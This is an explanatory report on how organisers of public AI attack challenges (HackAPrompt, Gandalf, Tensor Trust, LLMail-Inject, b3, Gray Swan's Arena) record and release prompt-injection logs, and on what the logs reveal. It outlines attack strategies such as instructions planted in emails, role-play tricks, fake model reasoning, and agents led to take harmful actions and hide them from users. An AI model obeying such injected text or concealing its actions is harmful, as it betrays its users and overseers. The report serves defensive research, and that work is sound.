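# Publishing the attack logs of public AI challenges: research value, risks and ways of release

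## What does a public AI attack challenge record?

A public challenge is a game or competition in which anyone who registers may attack an AI system under set rules. The targets are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most attacks are ordinary sentences. Organisers have run such challenges since at least 2023, some as free browser games and others for prize money. In October 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company had reopened its contest with $300,000 in prizes, this time for attacks on AI agents, which are models that can use software tools to act for a user. Every challenge leaves an attack log, a record of what participants typed, what the model answered and whether the attack worked.

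### How a challenge runs

The organiser first sets a goal that a machine can check. In the practice level of HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, the organisers told a model to translate English into Spanish and placed the participant's text at the end of that instruction. The participant had to make the model print "I have been PWNED" instead (*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, 2023, list of levels).

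In Gandalf, a game online since May 2023, players try to extract a password hidden in the model's instructions. They need the password to reach the next level, so a correct guess labels the attack as a success without manual grading. According to *Gandalf the Red* (2025), more than one million players had sent over 40 million prompts and guesses by early 2025.

In Tensor Trust, a browser game from a team led at UC Berkeley, players write both the attacks and the defences. Each player writes a defence that should make a model say "access granted" only when someone enters a secret code, then tries to break into other players' accounts. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (*Tensor Trust*, 2023) chose this simple task because deciding whether a model has broken the complicated instructions of a real application can take expensive human judgement.

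Attacks on agents are harder to judge. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition on Gray Swan's platform, asked participants to make an agent take a harmful action and conceal this in its final message to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two judges. A program compared the agent's tool calls with the target action, such as marking a particular email as read. A language model scored the final message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and an attack had to score above 7 on each. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the model. The organisers based the threshold of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A slightly different threshold would have changed some verdicts.

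Exact rules can also produce debatable scores. Tensor Trust counts a success only when the model's whole reply is "access granted", ignoring capitals and surrounding punctuation. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined replies that began with those words and then continued. The game had scored them as failures, but a coder who did not know the scores judged most of them to be successes.

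### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and red teaming

Most of these challenges test prompt injection, which is text that makes a model act against the instructions of the application or user. In an application built on a language model, the developer writes standing instructions (the system prompt, s), a user adds a request (u), and the application may add outside data such as emails, web pages or search results (d). Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write this input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as something to read. Prompt injection works because all three arrive as text, and any part of that text can influence what the model does next.

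A prompt injection is direct when the attacker types it into u. It is indirect when the text sits in d, as when a stranger sends an email containing an instruction and an assistant later reads the email and follows it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, point out that a third party mounts the indirect attack, often harming the model's own user.

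A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse for safety reasons, such as instructions for making a weapon. It needs no application around the model. Damianakis and Psounis give examples of how injections and jailbreaks differ. Making a customer-support bot recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks only the application's rules, while a trick question to a model with no system prompt may be a jailbreak but has no instructions to override. A single text can also be both. People confuse the terms often enough that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post to separate them. The distinction matters for a log because a successful jailbreak can leave the dangerous answer itself in the output column, while a successful injection may leave nothing worse than "access granted".

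Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with the owner's or organiser's permission. Developers often choose a group of people to do this. A public challenge is open to anyone who signs up, which brings in more people and more styles of attack, but the organiser knows very little about some of them.

### One attempt, field by field

Suppose a challenge is set in an imaginary village library. The target is an assistant that reads the librarian's email and can add calendar entries. The librarian has asked only for a summary of new messages, and participants must write an email that gets the assistant to enter "cake at noon" for Friday.

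Team 27 writes an email asking about opening hours and includes a sentence that reads like a reminder from the librarian. The challenge website places this email among four ordinary ones. The defence at this level is a filter, which scans the email for suspicious wording and lets it through. The model writes its summary and also calls the calendar tool, but with the entry "cake at 12". A checking program compares the call with the target and marks a failure because the words differ. Six minutes later the team changes one phrase, sends the email again and succeeds.

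The first try would leave a row like this one:

| Field | Entry | Research question | Privacy or security question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack text | The team's email | Which techniques do people use, and do they work elsewhere? | Can a reader copy the attack? Does it contain a name or other personal detail? |
| Target model | Model name and version | Do models differ in how easily they fail? | Does the row expose a weakness in a model still in use? |
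| Defence | The filter and its settings | Which protection stopped the attack, and which missed it? | Does a working product use the same filter? |
| Output | The summary and the calendar call | Was the verdict right? | Does the reply contain harmful or private material? |
| Success flag | Failure | How often do attacks work? | Can a would-be attacker sort the log for the texts that work? |
| Timestamp | Friday, 14:02 | How did the team revise its attack? | Can someone match the time with a participant's public post? |
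| Team identifier | 27 | Do many teams succeed, or a few very active ones? | Does the code link everything one team wrote? |

Actual logs vary in what they record. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the HackAPrompt playground log with columns for the level, the organiser's prompt, the participant's input, the model, its completion, the expected completion, a timestamp and a session identifier. Without the expected completion, a later reader cannot check the success flag. In the library example, the row would then show a calendar entry about cake but not why the attempt failed.

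The last two fields in the table are most useful together. Toyer and colleagues released numeric player identifiers and timestamps so that others could reconstruct each player's sequence of attacks, which is valuable for studying how people improve a failed attack. The identifiers are pseudonymous, meaning that a code replaces each player's name but still links that player's records. Anyone who identifies a player from a single careless message can therefore find everything else that player sent.

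cucho (2026) invited people to attack an email assistant and published a log of each message's sender and time, without its content. Entrants agreed that he could share the body of their emails, but not their addresses.

### What counts as one attack

Headline figures for these datasets count different things. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, participants could try a text on a model and read the reply before deciding whether to ask for a verdict. Dziemian and colleagues call each try an attempt, or chat, and each request for a verdict a submission. After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 judged submissions and 8,648 successes from 464 participants. Successes therefore make up 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, so an attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without its denominator. Most of the unjudged attempts probably failed, since participants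 had little reason to submit an attack they had seen fail, but no judge confirmed this.

Distinct attacks are the texts left after removing repeats, but researchers define repeats differently. Dziemian and colleagues removed a text only if an identical one had already gone to the same model in the same scenario, so one text sent to five models counts five times. Chen and colleagues ignored capitalisation and spacing across the whole Tensor Trust log and found 271,378 distinct texts in 563,349 records. Of those records, 415,644 were attacks on other players, of which 7.9% succeeded. Another 96,379 were tests that players ran against their own defences, and 51,326 were tries in a practice area. The game's first data release, in 2023, had 126,808 attacks and 69,906 distinct texts, so papers that rely on "the Tensor Trust data" may be describing datasets of very different sizes.

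Some rows contain no attack. Shaheer and colleagues found greetings such as "Hello!" in the HackAPrompt log and filtered out very short entries before training software to detect injections. This rule is sensible, but it may also discard short attacks that worked. Gandalf's 40 million entries include both prompts and password guesses.

Merged collections make the problem worse. Damianakis and Psounis combined twenty public datasets into 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Research benchmarks contributed templates that their makers had selected, while competitions contributed every distinct submission, successful or not. In two of the competitions, LLMail-Inject and the SaTML capture-the-flag contest, only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their objective. A researcher who treats every row as a working attack will be wrong about most rows from those two competitions.

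### Toy tasks, simulated applications and real products

The same attack text means different things depending on the model and task it targeted. HackAPrompt, Gandalf and Tensor Trust all set a toy task on a commercial model. In Tensor Trust, 78% of the attacks on other players targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest targeted models from Anthropic and Google. The bank account these models guarded existed only in the game. Toyer and colleagues regard resistance to such attacks as a prerequisite for resistance in more complex applications, which leaves open how well a model that passes the toy test would do in a real application.

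A simulated application comes closer to ordinary use. The Arena's agents handled shopping, medical and financial tasks, edited code and operated web pages, but another language model or a stored response often supplied the tools' output, and the organisers built simple web interfaces to stand in for booking systems and dashboards. Participants also saw the conversation up to the point where their text was inserted and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a criminal would rarely have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as the frequency of real-world attacks.

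Logs of attacks on a product in real use are scarce. A challenge run in 2026 by Fernando Irarrázaval, known as cucho, comes close. People sent real emails to an assistant running on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents, and tried to make it leak a file of secrets. Willison (2026) reported about 6,000 attempts, no leak, and a Google account suspended after too many messages came in. The target, however, was a test instance set up for the challenge. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval writes that most people made one-shot attempts, and that with unlimited funds he would have had the assistant answer every email, because each reply gives an attacker information. Since most people tried only once and without feedback, the log is weaker evidence of safety than the number of attempts suggests.

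The phrase "deployed model" often obscures these differences in descriptions of datasets. By the definition in Vassilev and colleagues' glossary, a developer deploys a model by making it available to users through a programming interface. GPT-3.5 Turbo in Tensor Trust therefore counts as deployed, but nobody had deployed the application around it. Most public datasets of attacks on "deployed models" likewise come from toy tasks or simulations.

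### Who has a stake in the log

Participants wrote the attacks, sometimes for a share of a prize, and may not want their failed attempts or identities made public. Organisers need participants' trust and often the cooperation of model developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, for example, helped design the Arena's scenarios. Developers want to see attacks on their own models early enough to respond. Outside researchers want the data to study attacks and check developers' claims about their defences. Users of the attacked systems have no part in the challenge, but they are harmed if someone uses a successful attack on the assistant that reads their email.

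These interests conflict because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a record of a plain-language attack contains the attack itself, ready to copy. Publishing a log can therefore help people repair AI systems, help others break them, and expose the participants who wrote it. An organiser has to decide which fields to release, to whom, and how soon.

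## What have organisers published and what have they held back?

Until mid-2025, organisers who wrote a paper about their challenge usually published nearly the whole attack log with it. Organisers of the largest challenges since then have released at most a small selection of attacks, and some have passed the rest to model developers and government institutes. The main reasons given in their papers are that some of the attacks may still work on commercial products and that a test built from the attacks loses its value once developers can train on it.

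### Early releases, 2022 to 2024

In an early release in 2022, Anthropic published 38,961 attacks on its own chat models, written by 324 crowdworkers it had hired rather than by entrants in a public challenge. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) discuss whether to release text that is often offensive and sometimes harmful. They released it, arguing that openness would help developers agree on shared norms and technical standards for red teaming.

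Public challenges followed in 2023. More than 2,800 people entered HackAPrompt, and its organisers released the prompts because researchers had little large-scale data on such attacks. Lakera, the AI security company behind Gandalf, lists the HackAPrompt file at 602,000 rows on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Tensor Trust's first release included 46,457 defences as well as attacks, so researchers could study both sides of the game without any real product being exposed.

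At DEF CON 31, a hacker conference held in Las Vegas in August 2023, 2,244 participants in the Generative Red Team challenge tried to make eight chat models reveal a hidden card number, state falsehoods or show bias, among other tasks. The organisers later published more than 17,000 conversations, many of them unrelated to prompt injection. Lakera made Mosscap, a variant of Gandalf, for the same conference, and its list of datasets shows 279,000 rows from Mosscap.

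The most detailed record from these years comes from a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. Teams wrote defences to stop a model from revealing a secret, and attackers then tried to extract it. In *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) published all 44 accepted defences and 137,063 chats from the attack phase. Of these chats, 5,461 led to a correct guess of the secret. There were far fewer different attacks than chats, since all the chats together begin with 40,878 distinct first messages, and the successful ones with only 1,548.

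Each SaTML record includes the whole conversation, the attacker's guesses, the model, the defending team, and the model's reply before and after each filter. In one example from the documentation, the model revealed the secret but a filter replaced its reply, so the attack failed. Without the intermediate steps, a reader would wrongly conclude that the model had not revealed it.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that others could use the data to develop stronger attacks or to train models that break defences automatically. They released it anyway under the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse. They judged the risks "very limited" because the task was narrow. That argument is plausible for a contest about short, invented secrets, but it would be much weaker for attacks that make an agent send money or delete files.

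### Gandalf and LLMail-Inject

Gandalf's main research release covers a special version of the game that ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024. The game assigned each player at random to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of application, and it shuffled the order of the middle levels. This let researchers compare defences without worrying that better players had faced one of them more often. *Gandalf the Red* reports 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users in 36,286 sessions.

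Before publishing the prompts, Lakera removed those in which software detected personal information. It released the rest of the experiment's data, along with processed versions in which it had rerun some attacks on several defences. This could count as a full release of the experiment's log, but the experiment's prompts make up less than 1% of what Gandalf's players had sent by early 2025.

The file's size is also easy to misreport. Lakera lists the main Gandalf file at 339,000 rows, about 60,000 more than the paper's count of prompts. The same list gives 279,000 rows for Mosscap, so a reader who searches for the paper's number may download the wrong dataset.

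Lakera says it published because openness leads to better security, as others can learn from weaknesses and fix them. It added a responsible-use licence that forbids attacking a system without its owner's consent. The MIT licence on the SaTML data has no such condition.

LLMail-Inject, a challenge that involved Microsoft, had a more realistic target than a password. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant to try to make it use its tools without the user's permission. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports 839 participants, 461,640 attempts and 208,095 distinct attacks. The organisers published all the submissions, successful or not, under the MIT licence, and also released the challenge's code. They withheld only a Microsoft classifier, software that separates attacks from harmless messages.

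This release is the strongest evidence that organisers can publish a large log of attacks on an agent in full. A company with products to protect took part, and the attacks were indirect injections, the kind that criminals could send to a real email assistant. But the assistant was built for the contest, and no customer depended on it.

### Agent Red Teaming, Kaggle and b3

The Agent Red Teaming competition, which Gray Swan ran in 2025, was far larger. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues (2025) report 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios, with more than 60,000 successes. They used the attacks to build a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. *LLMail-Inject*, whose own data was released at about the same time, describes the competition's data as "not released".

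In August 2025, OpenAI launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. It offered $500,000 for new weaknesses in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI promised to publish a report and an evaluation dataset based on the findings it validated. Participants could test the model on their own computers and submit only their best results, so there was no central record of failed attempts that OpenAI could release.

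The b3 benchmark shows how an organiser can separate stronger attacks from weaker ones. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) collected 194,331 distinct attacks from a closed trial of Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a newer version of the game. The trial's 947 users attacked ten simulated agent applications, such as a coding assistant, and each faced one of seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The game scored every attack from 0 to 100, and 10,935 attacks scored above 75, the threshold for success.

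The team then sent each successful attack to all seven models and averaged its scores. For each of the ten applications at each of three defence levels, it kept the seven attacks with the highest averages. The benchmark uses these 210 attacks, about 0.1% of those collected, and the public version leaves them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the withheld attacks averaged 0.56 across models and levels, and the public ones averaged 0.18.

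Bazinska and colleagues considered the risk of publishing the weaker attacks acceptable because most of the attacks depend on the application they were written for and are much less effective elsewhere. They removed the strongest attacks as a further precaution against misuse, which also makes it harder for model developers to tune their models to the test. Before the release, the team was contacting all affected developers so that they could fix their models.

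These reasons do not explain why so little was published. The paper refers readers to a dataset that Lakera lists as having only 630 rows. According to Inspect Evals' *b3* page, which documents the benchmark's code, each attack appears three times, once for each defence level, so the public file probably contains about 210 distinct attacks. It omits the 210 strongest attacks and some 193,900 others, although the paper's ethical statement mentions removing only "the most effective attacks".

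The b3 file also omits most of what makes a log useful for studying people. According to Inspect Evals, each entry gives the attack, the application's instructions and tools, the expected output, the attacker's goal and the type of task. The list includes no timestamps or player codes, which researchers would need to trace how a player improved an attack.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source “b3” Benchmark to Boost LLM Security for Agents* described a dataset of 19,433 attacks, almost exactly a tenth of the number in the paper. The lower figure could refer to a sample or be missing a digit. Neither figure matches the data that researchers can download.

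### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The release from Gray Swan's competition of late 2025 is the most careful so far in separating attacks to publish from attacks to hold back. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks by sampling up to nine successful ones for each combination of model and scenario. They reran these attacks on all 13 models from the competition and on two others, and used the results to help decide which attacks to publish.

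| Recipient | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The scenarios and judging software, and 95 successful attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba |
| Researchers who ask | An evaluation on the full benchmark |
| Partner laboratories | All attacks on their own models and on the open-weight models |
| The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI | The full competition data |

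The 95 public attacks had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, which outsiders cannot download. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a post on Gray Swan's website, Dziemian (2026) calls these attacks "safe to publish without compromising proprietary systems". They make up about a third of the Qwen attacks in the benchmark and 1.1% of all successful attacks. The organisers published none of the roughly 263,000 failed attempts.

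The label "safe" is based on a limited test. Dziemian and colleagues could test each attack only once per model, and they warn that a single run may be unreliable because attacks sometimes failed when repeated on the model they had first worked against. The test also does not protect people who use Qwen.

Gray Swan's paper describes the most widely successful attack templates only in outline, to prevent misuse. An appendix gives simplified examples of more than two dozen strategies, based on real submissions, so readers can learn what kinds of attack worked without seeing the exact texts.

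The post's second reason for the restrictions is that the benchmark stays useful for later tests if developers have not seen the attacks. The restrictions only partly achieve this for the partner laboratories, which also receive attacks to train their defences on. The benchmark has 337 attacks that originally succeeded on Anthropic's models and 957 that succeeded on open-weight models. If Anthropic received everything the paper promises to partners, it already holds both sets, which make up 48% of the benchmark. By the same calculation, OpenAI holds 46%.

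The paper says that "lab partners involved in this competition" receive complete data on their own models, but it does not name them. The competition also included models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which did not help design the scenarios, so it is uncertain whether every developer whose model failed saw the attacks. This matters most for Google, because participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro more often than any other model.

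Gray Swan has since held further rounds. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new open-weight model, lists competitions in five more periods up to August 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes for the October relaunch, which were worth over seven times the $40,000 of the 2025 competition. Reflection AI says it is co-sponsoring the contest to promote better models and safeguards, but gives no terms for the attack data. The way the data from the 2025 competition was divided is still the clearest indication of Gray Swan's practice.

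Kahn reports that Gray Swan also hosts private arenas for AI laboratories, sometimes with models whose safeguards are switched off. Participants are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements.

### Has practice moved from full to partial release?

The table below compares the releases. It omits OpenAI's Kaggle contest, which collected selected findings rather than a log. A dash means that confirmed information is missing.

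| Year and challenge | Target | Size of the log | Published | Withheld | Licence and stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Anthropic | Anthropic's chat models | 324 crowdworkers, 38,961 attacks | All the attacks | — | MIT; shared norms for red teaming |
| 2023, HackAPrompt | Toy tasks on three models | Over 2,800 people, about 602,000 prompts | The prompts | — | To provide large-scale data |
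| 2023, Tensor Trust | Imaginary bank accounts | 126,808 attacks, 69,906 distinct | Attacks, 46,457 defences, player numbers and times | Player names | To let others study how attacks improve |
| 2023, DEF CON 31 | Eight chat models | 2,244 people, over 17,000 conversations | The conversations | — | — |
| 2024, SaTML | Secrets behind 44 defences | 137,063 chats, 40,878 distinct first messages | All chats and accepted defences | — | MIT; narrow task, so limited risk |
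| 2025, Gandalf | Passwords held by three OpenAI models | 15,448 users, 279,675 prompts | Prompts from a five-week experiment | Prompts with personal information; most of the wider log | Responsible-use licence; openness improves security |
| 2025, LLMail-Inject | Simulated email assistant | 839 people, 461,640 attempts, 208,095 distinct attacks | All submissions and the code | A Microsoft classifier | MIT; research on defences |
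| 2025, Agent Red Teaming | 22 agents in 44 scenarios | 1.8 million attacks | Results and analysis | The log | — |
| 2025, b3 | Ten simulated agent applications | 947 users, 194,331 distinct attacks | About 210 weaker attacks and the code | The 210 strongest attacks and nearly all the others | To limit misuse and stop developers tuning models to the test |
| 2026, Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 13 models in 41 scenarios | 464 people, 271,588 attempts | 95 attacks and the software | All other attacks, except from partners and two institutes | To protect closed models and keep the test useful |

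In this group, organisers published nearly everything from the contests or experiments they described, up to and including LLMail-Inject. Of the three later logs, one stayed closed, and organisers published only about 0.1% of the attacks collected for b3 and 0.03% of those collected for the Arena. But the software for running the tests is still public for both b3 and the Arena.

Ten releases are too few to establish a general trend, and all three restricted ones come from two companies, Lakera and Gray Swan. University researchers ran Tensor Trust and the SaTML contest, so the change may partly reflect who organises the large challenges. The table also overrepresents open releases, because an organiser who keeps a log secret may never publish a paper about it, as with Gray Swan's private arenas.

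### Targets, benchmarks and money

Stronger target models explain some of the change. Gray Swan chose its 95 public attacks because they had failed on closed models, so concern for commercial systems shaped the release. But participants in HackAPrompt, Tensor Trust and Gandalf also attacked commercial models in use at the time, and the organisers published the results. Their tasks were different, and an attack that extracts an invented password is less useful to a criminal than one that makes an agent leak a financial document. The possible harm of the task probably mattered as much as the strength of the model, although no organiser compares the two.

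The closest comparison is between two releases by the same company, Lakera, in 2025. Early in the year it released the Gandalf experiment almost whole, but in November it published only the weaker attacks from b3. The Gandalf attacks targeted three OpenAI models guarding a password, while the b3 attacks targeted seven models in agent applications. The purposes also differed. Lakera built the Gandalf dataset to study defences, and developers who trained on it would not have spoiled that study. It built b3 to rank models, and a developer who trained on the test attacks could get a better score without making its model safer in general.

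The move towards benchmarks is the best-documented explanation, since both Lakera and Gray Swan give it as a reason. It also explains why organisers still withhold old attacks. If misuse were the only concern, they could publish attacks once developers had fixed the weaknesses, but a benchmark has to remain secret for as long as people use it.

Commercial interest is harder to assess. A log of successful attacks is valuable to a company that sells security testing, as Gray Swan does. Reflection AI paid Gray Swan to test its model with Shade, a program that writes attacks automatically and had been trained partly on techniques from the Arena. Publishing the full log would give competitors the same training material for free. Gray Swan does not include this among its stated reasons, so the link between its business and its decision to withhold the log is an inference.

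The other releases show that a commercial interest does not always lead to secrecy. Lakera sells protection against prompt injection and still published the Gandalf experiment. Microsoft sells AI assistants and took part in LLMail-Inject, whose organisers withheld only a classifier. Companies may be more willing to share attacks when their product is the defence rather than a library of attacks, but two cases are too few to establish this.

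Sponsors had the opportunity and a motive to influence the Arena's release, but the paper's statement of contributions records no request from them about the data. It mentions only advice on the competition, the scenarios, the scoring and the text. Anthropic proposed the competition, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's authors. A developer has good reason to keep attacks on its own models from the public and from rivals, and under the Arena's arrangement each partner sees attacks on its own closed models but not on those of the others. Gray Swan's interest in keeping its benchmark secret could have led to much the same arrangement.

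## What can researchers learn from real attack logs?

A list of successful attacks proves that certain texts can work. Researchers also need the failed attempts to measure how often a method works, and they need the order of attempts and an ID for each participant to learn how people arrive at a success.

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to tag attempts from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with 27 strategies, about four per attempt. Participants gave the model a supposedly valid reason for the harmful action in 138,511 attempts, of which 3.5% succeeded. They inserted fake reasoning made to look like the model's own in 13,878 attempts, of which 4.3% succeeded. A list of only the successful attempts would contain about eight times as many false justifications as pieces of fake reasoning, so a reader could easily conclude that justifications work better. The difference in success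 rates is small, though. The rate was between 3.0% and 4.3% for 24 of the 27 strategies, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that a participant who repeats one strategy many times can distort the figures.

### How much effort does a successful attack take?

The main phase of LLMail-Inject, the email assistant challenge, ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and had 40 tasks. Each task paired one of two models, Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini, with a set of emails and a defence. Three kinds of defence tried to detect attacks. A text classifier checked the wording of the email. TaskTracker checked the model's internal activity for signs that the emails had drawn it away from the user's request. The judging model was a language model instructed to read the email and decide whether it contained an injection.

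*LLMail-Inject* reports how many emails teams sent before their first success against each detector. It also reports the team success rate (TSR), the share of teams attempting a task that eventually solved it. The TSR figures below come from the task in which teams had to make GPT-4o-mini leak a number from another email.

| Detector | Average tries before first success | Spread (±) | TSR on the leak task |
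|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 | 60% |
| TaskTracker | 159 | 519 | 44% |
| Judging model | 506 | 948 | 32% |

To calculate the averages, the organisers counted each team's submissions to a task before its first success. A list of only the successful emails would not show whether a team succeeded on its second try or its thousandth.

The number of tries teams needed varied widely. The average for the text classifier was 89, with a spread of 426, which appears to be a standard deviation. A typical team therefore probably needed far fewer than 89 tries, since a few teams with very high counts can raise the average. For example, if nine teams each needed 10 tries and a tenth needed 800, the average would also be 89, with a standard deviation of 237. *LLMail-Inject* gives no medians, but anyone can calculate them from the published log.

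The averages also leave out every team that gave up, which is why the TSR is useful. It too depends on records of failed attempts, because researchers cannot tell from successes alone which teams tried. In the challenge's second phase, no team beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were active at once, so a list of successes for that task would be empty, and researchers could not tell from it whether anyone had made an attempt.

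Some tries repeated or varied earlier emails, and others contained no attack. The organisers did not penalise repeats, and some teams sent the same email again because Phi-3 answered inconsistently. One leading team had a language model write variations of a successful email and reported one success for every 10 to 15 variations. Other participants sent harmless messages to see how a defence reacted. The organisers used a language model to label the texts from the main phase, and it labelled 9,452 of them as containing no injection.

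The order in which teams tackled the tasks also affects the averages. Two leading teams reported that attacks that fooled the judging model usually also fooled the other two detectors. A team that had already beaten the judge could therefore beat the text classifier almost immediately, which would lower the classifier's average. The judge was the hardest detector by both measures in the table, but the ratio of 506 to 89 is not a reliable measure of how much harder it was.

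The log also contains near misses, because the challenge recorded what the model did even when a detector had flagged the email. Of about 371,000 submissions in the main phase, about 3,000 passed every test. Detectors caught another 21,400, about seven for each success, that had made the model send exactly the message the attacker wanted.

*LLMail-Inject* also takes near misses as a sign that avoiding detection makes it harder to manipulate the model. The model called the email tool in 19% of the submissions that a detector caught, but in only 4% of the others. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some tasks had no detector and all their submissions count as undetected. These tasks used spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. In most of them, almost nothing worked against Phi-3, perhaps because the model could not process the marked text.

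### How do attack methods improve and spread?

A success flag can also mark the wrong attempt. In Tensor Trust, a player could trick the model into revealing another player's secret code and then type the code in. The game counted the trick as a failure, because the model had not replied "access granted", and counted entering the code as a success. A list of successes would therefore have contained the stolen codes but not the messages that obtained them. To find those messages, Toyer and colleagues searched the log for ones after which the model printed the code or the attacker immediately entered it, and found 2,326.

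The team added 1,586 attacks that seemed to have overridden a defence directly, then searched all 3,912 for common strategies using latent Dirichlet allocation, a form of topic modelling. The algorithm treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. In a newspaper archive, "goal", "referee" and "league" might form one topic. The algorithm does not name the topics, so people have to inspect them and do so. Toyer and colleagues generated 41 topics, dropped the incoherent ones, merged similar ones and ended up with 16 strategies.

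The researchers then plotted how common the leading strategies were in each of nine weeks. At first, most players simply asked the model for the code or for access. Many later adopted a role-play in which the model became a talking door with a new code. After that, players turned to a rare word fragment that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat correctly.

Toyer and colleagues call this pattern "viral". They report that players studied attacks that had succeeded against their own accounts and used the same strategies to strengthen their attacks on others. Methods could plausibly have spread this way, but weekly totals do not trace any strategy from one player to the next. Some ideas also came from outside the game, so two players with the same strategy may have read the same post. A 2023 blog post had listed the word fragment among several that confuse the model, and a Twitter user had shown that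 repeated characters could derail it.

The log could support a stronger test because it records times and has codes for both attacker and defender. A researcher could check whether players who have had a strategy used against them adopt it sooner than other players, which the weekly chart does not show.

The frequencies in the chart are also "very rough estimates", in the team's words. The counts for the 16 strategies add up to 1,839, so more than half of the 3,912 attacks fit none of them. The selection favoured popular attacks, because the team excluded attacks that overrode a defence unless players had used them against more than one account. An attack written for a single opponent therefore could not appear in the chart, however well it worked.

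The order of attempts in the Arena shows that successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of working attacks during the contest. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 suddenly became more frequent at about the time participants discovered templates that worked in many scenarios. Outsiders cannot check either pattern because the failed attempts have not been published.

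### How many people make up "the crowd"?

Very few people wrote the Arena's reusable templates. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for families of nearly identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios. They converted each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, linked pairs of attacks with a similarity score above 0.8, and treated each connected group as a family.

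The researchers found five families of attacks. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The three families that worked in the next most scenarios also each came from a single person. The fifth family was the second largest, with 19 attacks from nine people, but it worked in only three scenarios.

This result is partly due to the method, which finds texts with almost the same wording. Such texts often come from one person reusing a template. If several people expressed the same idea in different words, the method might not have grouped their texts into a family. But participation was also concentrated overall. The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, whether measured by attempts, submissions or successes.

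Claims about what "the crowd" can do therefore depend on a few dozen people. Without the person who wrote the largest attack family, the models might have looked safer in many scenarios, and another expert might have exposed weaknesses that nobody found. A large number of attempts does not remove this uncertainty. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. Treating tens of thousands of attempts as independent would produce an interval about this narrow. But attempts by the same person are not independent, so another group of participants could easily achieve a rate outside it. With participant codes, a researcher could recalculate the interval by resampling people instead of attempts.

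Concentration among a few participants affects other findings less. A working attack exposes a weakness no matter who wrote it, and one skilled criminal can harm many users. The ranking of models is also somewhat protected, because most models faced between 130 and 160 different participants, and the models that failed more often had not clearly attracted more people.

### Which methods do public datasets cover?

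Researchers need common labels to compare methods across challenges, but public datasets do not share any. In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis released PICorpus, which merges twenty public datasets, and PIAtlas, a system for classifying attacks. They started with 868,374 records and removed exact duplicates, which made up almost half, but they kept texts that differed by a single space as separate attacks.

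Gandalf, Mosscap, LLMail-Inject and the SaTML contest supplied 94% of the distinct attacks that remained in PICorpus, which does not include HackAPrompt or Tensor Trust. For LLMail-Inject and SaTML, PICorpus also records whether attacks succeeded. In LLMail-Inject, 1.4% of distinct submissions achieved their goal (2,027 of 148,514), compared with 4.9% in SaTML (2,354 of 47,682). The combined rate of 2% mostly reflects LLMail-Inject, which supplied three-quarters of the two contests' texts.

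PIAtlas classifies an attack by how its author built the text, regardless of its purpose or how it reaches the model. It has six classes, and one attack can belong to several. Damianakis and Psounis had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 attack templates and quote the words that justified each label. Damianakis then labelled 300 of them without seeing Claude's answers, and agreed with Claude on 97.7% of the individual decisions.

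The labelled set included 4,663 templates from thirteen research benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject. Damianakis and Psounis also classified thirteen security incidents that researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026.

| Class | What the text does | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject | Incidents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Gives an instruction or cancels an earlier one | 99% | 99% | 13 |
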